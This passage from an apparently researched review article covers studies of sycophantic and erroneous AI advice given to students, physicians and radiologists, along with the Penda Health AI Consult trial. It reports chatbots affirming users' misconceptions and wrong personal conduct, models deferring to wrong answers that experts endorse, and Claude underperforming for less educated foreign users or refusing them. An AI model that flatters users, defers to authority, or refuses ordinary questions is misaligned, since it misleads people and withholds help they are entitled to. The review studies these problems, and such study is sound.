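This calculation treats all wrong guesses alike, which may make the models look worse than they are. GPT-4.1 nano mostly kept its estimates for options it had rated nearly certain or nearly impossible, much as Shapira and colleagues' theory would suggest. Beginners often get basic things wrong, and a model is likely to be correct and confident about those. An expert is more likely to be wrong about something difficult, where the model is also unsure. A beginner's typical mistake may therefore be easier for a model to correct than an expert's, even though beginners make more mistakes.

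These models are old, and they could reply only with a letter, which left them no room to work through the problem. Current flagship models are probably less swayed by a user's wrong guess on exam questions. Reassurance from relatives affected ChatGPT Health's advice, which suggests that models may be more easily swayed on matters of judgment.

### Two chatbots and 24 beginners

Arvin simulated students with lines in a prompt, while *Invisible Saboteurs* studied real beginners working through a longer task. The 24 participants were undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning and answered about three of five screening questions correctly. They had to repair two short programs, one that trained a model to identify people with high incomes and one that trained a model to identify good wines. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. For example, one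 group in the income data outnumbered the other ten to one, and the program did not correct for this imbalance.

Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The researchers balanced the order and did not tell the students that the chatbots differed. Before starting, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to raise those ideas with the chatbot.

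Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each, another LLM that could see the solutions read the student's message and listed the beliefs and misconceptions behind it. The chatbot received this list but not the solutions. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them or suggest an alternative. They gave the other chatbot no such instructions, because they had found that GPT-4.1 tends to correct misconceptions once it has a list of them.

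The researchers tested both chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 that did not. An LLM judge found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 68% of the questions with a misconception and the sycophantic one more accurate on 23%. The two did not clearly differ in accuracy on the other questions.

The students' results differed much more. The researchers measured how much of the gap in F1 score between the broken program and a fully repaired one each student closed. F1 is high when a model detects most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap on average. With the sycophantic one, they closed 5%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003).

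The students put misconceptions into their questions and followed the advice about equally often with both chatbots. But with the sycophantic chatbot they spent about 47% of their working time on changes that followed bad advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked a misguided question, received a confirmation along with irrelevant code, and then spent several rounds trying to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterward.

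Before and after using each chatbot, the students also rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved initially wrong ratings toward the truth (p = 0.028), while the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on them. Neither chatbot clearly changed ratings that were already right.

The researchers do not give a simple rate of corrected misconceptions, and the number of correct beliefs students held at the end did not clearly differ between the two chatbots. The benefit was mainly in how strongly students held their beliefs. Direct correction did not always work. One student rejected a correct warning about overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data too closely, and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of the warning.

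In interviews, only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the two chatbots that related to agreeableness. Five mentioned something else, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. The students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They tended to think they had improved the program more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so some could tell that the work had gone better. But several attributed any difference to their own questions. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student hadn't asked an open question.

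Twenty-four students were enough to detect an effect this large because each used both chatbots and so served as their own comparison. They were too few to measure its size reliably, particularly as results varied widely from student to student. The study also didn't test an ordinary chatbot. It compared one instructed never to correct anybody with one whose helper had the answer key, so nobody can tell how much of the 44-point difference was harm from sycophancy and how much was help from the answer key. The researchers accept that their setup may have exaggerated the effect. They had also encouraged the students to state their guesses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with than it might usually get.

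The study had no experts, so it can't show that beginners suffer more, but it does give one reason to expect that they do. The two chatbots were about equally accurate when a question contained no misconception, so an expert who voiced none would have received similar help from either. It is unknown whether an expert who did voice a misconception would have noticed that the chatbot was wrong to agree. One student thought so, saying that wrong information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field". Among the 24 participants, those who knew more about machine learning were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, but they all had similar levels of knowledge.

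Students who used LLMs often seemed to lose less from the sycophantic chatbot, at least in their ratings of the 12 statements. This could mean that experience with AI protects people even if they lack domain expertise, or that frequent users learned more from both chatbots. The analysis can't rule out the second explanation because the statistical model had no separate term for how often people used LLMs.

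### When the user seems educated or expert

Models may also respond to who the user appears to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions. One invented user, Jimmy, comes from a small town in Texas, had little schooling and fixes old cars, while another is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. The biographies didn't suggest an answer, so if a model did worse for Jimmy, it would not be because it was agreeing with him.

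On a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, all three models they tested were less accurate for the less educated users than when there was no biography. Accuracy also fell for users whose biographies were in imperfect English. The cleanest comparison used pairs of biographies that described the same hobbies in very similar language but differed in education. These are the shares of 1,000 science questions that the models answered correctly:

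| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 barely changed here, although it did slightly worse for less educated users in some other experiments. Llama 3 did much worse with any of these biographies, but better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. Most of its drop must have come from having a biography in the prompt at all. Claude showed the pattern the researchers feared, especially for the less educated Iranian.

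Some of Claude's missing answers in these experiments were refusals. Across the main set of biographies, it refused less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Asked which bombs release much more of their energy as heat, Claude correctly said nuclear bombs when given no biography, but it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing weapons and suggested fishing or folk music instead.

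In several of the replies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues print, though, Claude seems to have mistaken the user's biography for its own. Asked about investing, it answered in broken English that people in "my village" don't worry about such things. That mistake is less likely in an ordinary chat. The biographies were also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier. But the general concern still applies, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have much the same information about its users.

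In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five newer models, whose weights anyone can download, answer patients and doctors differently. They registered their predictions before scoring any answers. Answers to 50 harmless medical questions averaged 188 words when the user gave no introduction, 259 when the user claimed to be a patient and 268 when the user claimed to be a physician. The 9-word difference between patients and physicians could easily be chance.

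The researchers had also predicted, wrongly, that people who claimed expertise would get fewer safety warnings. On a separate set of safety questions, 94% of answers to physicians and 91% of answers to anonymous users included a warning. Patients got one 99% of the time, perhaps because their introduction mentioned a new prescription, which itself calls for caution.

These results are mildly reassuring about how patients are treated, but Sadi and colleagues did not measure whether the medical answers were correct, and they did not include anyone like Jimmy. The study therefore doesn't contradict the results for Claude.

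The study also tested incomplete questions, which bear more directly on beginners. The researchers removed an essential detail from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time. Otherwise they accepted the question as it stood, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. Their wrong answers sounded about as sure whether the question was complete or incomplete. People new to a subject are more likely to leave out the detail that matters, as the participants in the Oxford trial did when they described their symptoms.

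So far, apparent expertise has either helped the user or made little difference. But *Who Endorsed It?* found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when someone of higher rank endorsed it. In the clearest case, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of a set of medical exam questions right without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did.

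Agreeable answers may not hurt beginners most, because although experts state fewer false beliefs, a model may be more likely to agree with the ones they do state. Using the figures for DeepSeek-R1, a first-year student would have to be wrong about 19 times as often as a physician for the total damage to be equal (35.6/1.9 ≈ 19). A right answer from the physician raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 points, but she didn't need help on those questions. On the questions where she did, the model was right less than a fifth of the time.

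The true difference is probably smaller. The endorsement came from a third person rather than the user, and the researchers chose this case because it showed the pattern most clearly. The largest of the 11 models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers also read the probability of each answer letter directly, so the models could not reason in writing before answering. One model designed for reasoning scored about 26% on the medical questions with no endorsement, roughly what guessing would give, so it had little basis for rejecting an answer that a physician endorsed.

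Leaving out the job title may not prevent the problem. The researchers compared the models' internal activity on answers written in an expert's style and in a schoolchild's style, with no titles in either. When they subtracted this difference from a model's activity as it answered exam questions, physicians' endorsements of wrong answers did less damage. The models therefore seem to represent expert titles and expert prose in related ways, so a doctor who writes like one might get some of the same deference without mentioning the title. The researchers did not test this with real users.

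### Why users don't turn against agreeable chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people keep liking sycophancy even when it leads them into mistakes. Their study, published in *Science*, deals with personal conflicts rather than factual tasks, so they could not mark answers right or wrong and compared the models with human opinion instead. Eleven models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In the study's 2025 preprint, the models sided with the writer in an average of 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

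In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

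Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* adds that participants in the published study rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When someone asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model gave an answer that a reader could take for a balanced opinion, saying that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

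The effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. This is weak evidence against treating sycophancy as a beginner's problem. But the study did not compare people with more and less knowledge of a subject, and it's hard to say what expertise would mean when people ask about their own quarrels.

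Patients and students may not prefer sycophantic answers when they ask factual questions. A student with a broken program wants it to work and can see whether it does, whereas a person in a quarrel wants to be in the right. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* showed no clear preference for the sycophantic chatbot, but they didn't rate it lower for helpfulness or reliability either. A developer who relied on those ratings would have had little reason to choose the other chatbot, which helped students fix the program.

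## Medical students and physicians given planted errors

Medicine has many beginners and many experts, so it is a good place to test whether expertise protects people from bad advice. Several research teams have done this by planting errors in AI advice to see who catches them. This lets them give everyone the same mistake. But the researchers also choose how convincing to make it, so these trials can't show how often people meet such errors in ordinary use.

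### Misleading explanations for junior students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw only the questions, another also saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion. These are the results that Solan (2026) reported in *Study*, a news article about the trial:

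| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading text | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

In the misleading group, 91% of answers were wrong, and 70% of those were the option the text argued for. Students in this group therefore chose that option about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% without an explanation. On the more persuasive questions, they chose it 82% of the time, compared with 18% without an explanation.

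Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident, even when their answers were wrong. Students who saw correct explanations were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, on this task, false explanations harmed these students more, and more reliably, than correct ones helped them. The evidence for the harm is good. A score of 21% is about what guessing would give if the questions had the usual four or five options, so these students had few right answers to lose, but they still lost more than half of them.

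It is harder to understand why correct explanations helped students so little. Scores could have risen by 79 points but rose by two, even though the correct explanations looked much like the misleading ones that students readily followed. Perhaps the correct explanations described the disease without pointing as plainly to one of the options. They are a poor model of a chatbot that names the right disease, because they barely changed anyone's answer.

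### A trial in which students gained

Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that ChatGPT-4o made students' diagnoses much more accurate. They asked 68 students at Marburg University in Germany to diagnose three vignettes using ordinary resources, mostly Google and a medical reference site, and randomly assigned some to use ChatGPT as well. Those students answered first without ChatGPT and again after consulting it. Their final diagnoses were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% in the control group and 71.6% for ChatGPT alone.

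No one planted errors in this trial, but ChatGPT made one by itself. One vignette described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and ChatGPT usually diagnosed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that by definition begins in childhood. The paper's percentages can be turned back into numbers of right answers:

| | Control group | ChatGPT alone | Students with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
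| Rheumatoid arthritis (34 answers) | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| Other two vignettes (68 answers) | 14 | 67 | 61 |
| All three (102 answers) | 33 | 73 | 79 |

The students therefore beat ChatGPT only because of the arthritis vignette. On the other two, they did slightly worse than it did. They did not need ChatGPT for the arthritis vignette, since 25 of the 34 had the right diagnosis before consulting it and only 18 had it afterward. At least seven of the 25 (28%) abandoned a right answer, which is close to the roughly 30% that the skin-lesion experiments imply for lay people reading LLM explanations.

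Nobody in the control group correctly diagnosed the vignette about granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while 85% of the students with ChatGPT did. Most of ChatGPT's benefit came from cases like this, where the students probably hadn't thought of the disease and ChatGPT named it.

Two students caught the arthritis error by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease, then kept their original diagnosis. Comparing that limit with the patient's age requires very little knowledge of rheumatology. Roemer and colleagues recommend asking at least one challenging follow-up question when in doubt, though they have not tested this practice separately.

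The two trials had similar results on confidence. Before the Marburg students used ChatGPT, the more confident ones were more often right. Afterward, their average confidence was 7.0 out of 10, up from 5.2, but a student's confidence no longer predicted whether they were right.

A classroom exercise with a chatbot also helped more students than it hurt. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them diagnose one case before and after consulting the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the students who started out weakest gained most. Both those who improved and those who worsened rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence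 from harmful. But a misled student would be correct to call the chatbot influential, so the rating doesn't show whether she thought it had helped.

### Why the student trials disagree

The results in Marburg and the Chinese trial differed mainly because of how much the good advice helped. ChatGPT was right 72% of the time in Marburg, whereas the misleading explanations in the Chinese trial were always wrong, but this accounts for only part of the difference. Taking *G* as 2 points and *L* as 12 from Teng and colleagues' results, an assistant that was right 72% of the time would still have lowered their students' accuracy by about 2 points. It would have had to be right about 86% of the time to leave their accuracy unchanged.

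The form of the questions probably accounts for some of that. The Marburg students had to produce a diagnosis themselves, so a chatbot that named a rare disease gave them something they lacked, whereas a multiple-choice exam already lists the right answer. The Marburg students were also further along in their training, could look things up and question ChatGPT, and took more time when they used it (505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group). Staff made sure that they entered the whole case with a standard prompt, whereas many participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms.

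Even a properly set up AI tool doesn't always help students, though. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested students on the same three vignettes with Ada, the app that helped lay people in the German triage trial. It did not significantly improve the students' accuracy.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the misleading-explanation trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who engaged with it more later reported better AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical-thinking scores. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain the better result in the survey. That is plausible, but the survey relied on students' own reports and did not test whether they could reject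 a wrong diagnosis. The Marburg students also gained a great deal without a clinician supervising their reasoning.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Physicians know much more medicine than these students. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had also completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, use conventional resources or rely on their own judgment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

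Half the physicians received six unaltered, error-free recommendations from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six. Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant was in, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

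The errors affected the diagnosis as well as the reasoning. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with the planted errors, a difference of about 19 of the 132 diagnoses in each group.

This seriously limits the claim that expertise protects people. In the skin-lesion experiments, physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but it was already low. The physicians in this study started with higher accuracy and became less accurate when given the planted errors, even though they had AI training and were free to ignore the advice. They still resisted much of the bad advice. Assuming the planted errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the physicians made the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones.

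The physicians' 14-point drop isn't directly comparable to the 14-point gap between students given misleading explanations and those given correct ones. The students' explanations were misleading on every question, whereas only half of the physicians' cases contained errors. If the physicians' whole drop came from those cases, their scores on them fell by about 28 points. If physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT also lost nothing, the drop on those cases was about 40 points among those who did.

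Those larger figures don't show that physicians are easier to mislead than students either. The students chose from a list and could lose only about 21 points, while the physicians wrote out their reasoning for partial credit and could lose many more. The physicians' trial also had no group without AI, so part of the 14 points may be help the physicians missed out on, rather than a drop below what they would have scored alone. In terms of the earlier formula, the trial measures *G* and *L* together and can't separate them.

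### The same errors for students and experienced doctors

A fairer comparison gives both groups the same task. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Participants had to decide whether each eardrum was normal, showed an acute infection or had fluid behind it. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with diagnoses that the researchers attributed to a fictitious AI. Eighteen of these diagnoses were right and three were wrong.

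The first two rows of the table show accuracy before and after the AI's advice. The last two rows are approximate because they come from rounded ratios the researchers published.

| | Medical students | Doctors, up to 5 years' work | Doctors, 6–10 years | Doctors, 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 69% → 83% | 64% → 81% | 67% → 83% | 71% → 87% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 35% → 17% | 40% → 24% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |
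| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 48% | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |

The most experienced doctors lost 20 points to wrong advice, slightly more than the students' 18, because they had more right answers initially. They were still about twice as accurate as the students when the AI was wrong. They also followed good advice more often than the students and bad advice less often. Physicians likewise deferred less than students on the same skin-lesion task, but that comparison mostly measured ability, whereas the last row here counts only people who were initially right.

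Experience gives doctors a real but modest advantage. In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors abandoned nearly half of their right answers when the AI disagreed. The researchers nevertheless write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", apparently because of the group's ratio of answers abandoned to answers kept. That ratio was 0.9, which means only that the doctors kept slightly more right answers than they abandoned.

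The study also included only three photographs for which the AI's answer was wrong, and these were harder than the others. The students' starting accuracy on them was 35%, about what guessing among three options would give, so many of their right answers were probably guesses. It is reasonable to give up a guess when a machine disagrees. Some people also change their answers on a second look for no good reason. When participants and the AI had both been right, the participants still switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time.

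Experience made a bigger difference in an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes. They gave 27 radiologists AI ratings of how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, and deliberately made 12 of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. Experience therefore mattered mostly when the AI was wrong, though even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of those mammograms.

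Not every study finds a clear difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers were more accurate than radiography students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The study is a weak test of the effect of long experience, because many of the radiographers may have qualified only recently and all the participants viewed the images on their own devices, where accuracy was low.

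### Warnings and traffic lights

If training and experience don't fully protect people, the software might help them notice errors, most simply by showing a general warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three vignettes with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

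Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Few students followed the advice even without the warning, which also left little for it to reduce.

Following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake in this trial either, because the researchers had written each vignette to fit both diagnoses. The trial therefore measured how readily students gave way, not how well they spotted errors. The rate was low, whereas the junior students in Teng and colleagues' trial followed misleading explanations far more often. Kıyak's students had more training, had already committed to an answer, and had little reason to give it up because it fit the case.

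Asking doctors to think about their trust in an AI has not helped much. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did a trust-calibration exercise were no more accurate than physicians who did not. Those who did the exercise overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise did not show them that they were too trusting and, like a general warning, gave them no information about the case in front of them.

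In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested signals meant to keep physicians from relying too much on AI. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to diagnose six vignettes with or without the signals. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The group with signals also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a colored light.

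According to the protocol that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for every recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful improvement if it holds up, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The gain can't be measured against the 14-point harm in the team's earlier trial, because that trial used different recommendations and compared flawed advice with sound advice. The physicians got the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

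Planted errors may also make the lights look more effective than they would be in practice. The researchers, not ChatGPT, introduced the errors, and an LLM may easily detect a mistake that it would not have made. ChatGPT's own errors may be harder to detect, particularly because GPT-5.1 is one of the three models that assess the recommendation. If all three make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

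### When the reassuring sign is wrong

The average score in the traffic-light trial doesn't show how a misleading green light affects physicians. The closest evidence comes from a study of citations, which, like a green light, give people a reason to trust a particular answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

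Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. How they responded to the LLM depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported it:

| | No passage seemed to support the LLM | At least one passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
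| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When the citations seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when the citations seemed not to support it. Checking the cited passages therefore protected physicians mainly when they noticed the lack of support.

Apparent support was a weak guide to whether the LLM was right. In the cases in the table, physicians saw support for 71% of the LLM's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians often missed this.

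The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing citations. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated the passages more generously. That would make the citations look more influential than they were. A stronger experiment would attach good and bad citations at random to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

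In all, the physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%), on questions from their own field. This rate is no lower than the rough estimate for lay people judging moles. We can't tell from these figures which group is more easily misled, because the physicians' questions were much harder and the LLM offered evidence, but they don't suggest that specialists are nearly immune to its errors.

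### Radiologists and the form of an explanation

Experts might do better if an LLM showed its reasoning in a form they could check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, and each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One form of advice gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another listed five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. The researchers planted no errors and did not correct the ones GPT-4 made.

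In the table, "followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis or the first item on its list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
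| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice much less often than those who saw the list of five, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones.

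Even that would be better than the result for the lay people judging moles, who followed both good and bad advice more often when an LLM explained it. The evidence is shaky, though, because GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format. It was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and seven when it made a list. Radiologists may have chosen some of the lists' extra wrong diagnoses even without GPT-4's advice.

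The step-by-step group also benefited from more accurate answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so the advantage disappeared. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most, but it does mean a hospital shouldn't expect a 12-point gain from changing the format of the same answer.

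GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the radiologist groups. The radiologists caught some of its errors, but they lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

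## Clinics that adopted AI: skill gained and skill lost

The physicians in these experiments each worked through a limited set of questions or cases, so the experiments could measure the immediate effect of a wrong answer, but not how months of working with AI change what a clinician can do without it. Two deployments with real patients give some evidence on that, though their results at first seem to conflict. Clinicians in Nairobi seemed to learn from working with an LLM, while experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced an image-recognition system.

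### An LLM that checks each decision

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat everything from coughs to chest pain after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They know far more medicine than their patients but have much less training than specialists.

In 2024 Penda gave its clinicians an LLM assistant that they could consult by pressing a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then rebuilt it as AI Consult, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests. Clinicians no longer have to ask for advice, because the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o whenever they fill in one part of it, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and move on. The model returns a color, a reason for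 it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her decision. In early tests, AI Consult raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made it more lenient about such gaps to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

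Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult. On any other day, she says, "That child would have just gone home."

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in patients' health

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits. AI Consult also ran in the background for the second group, with its alerts hidden, so the researchers knew which alerts it would have raised. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

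The table covers the main study period, which began on March 1. The error rates are approximate because they come from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
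| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

AI Consult therefore prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. The physicians still found a treatment error in half of the visits where clinicians had AI Consult. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

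A more serious problem is that the physicians rated the written record without seeing the patient. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with it and 490 without. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would have scored worse than one who recorded it. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore be better note-keeping.

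Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. How often patients went elsewhere for care was an even poorer measure of quality, because those who had received inappropriate medication went elsewhere less often than the rest (7.9% against 12.3%).

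Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, but the reports include two deaths in which its alerts might have helped. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult, and the software generated several red alerts that the clinician was not shown. An infant with low oxygen saw a clinician who had access, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen.

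OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyze the results and write the paper. It employed seven of the 18 authors and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's interest could have affected the results, but an independent trial was clearly desirable.

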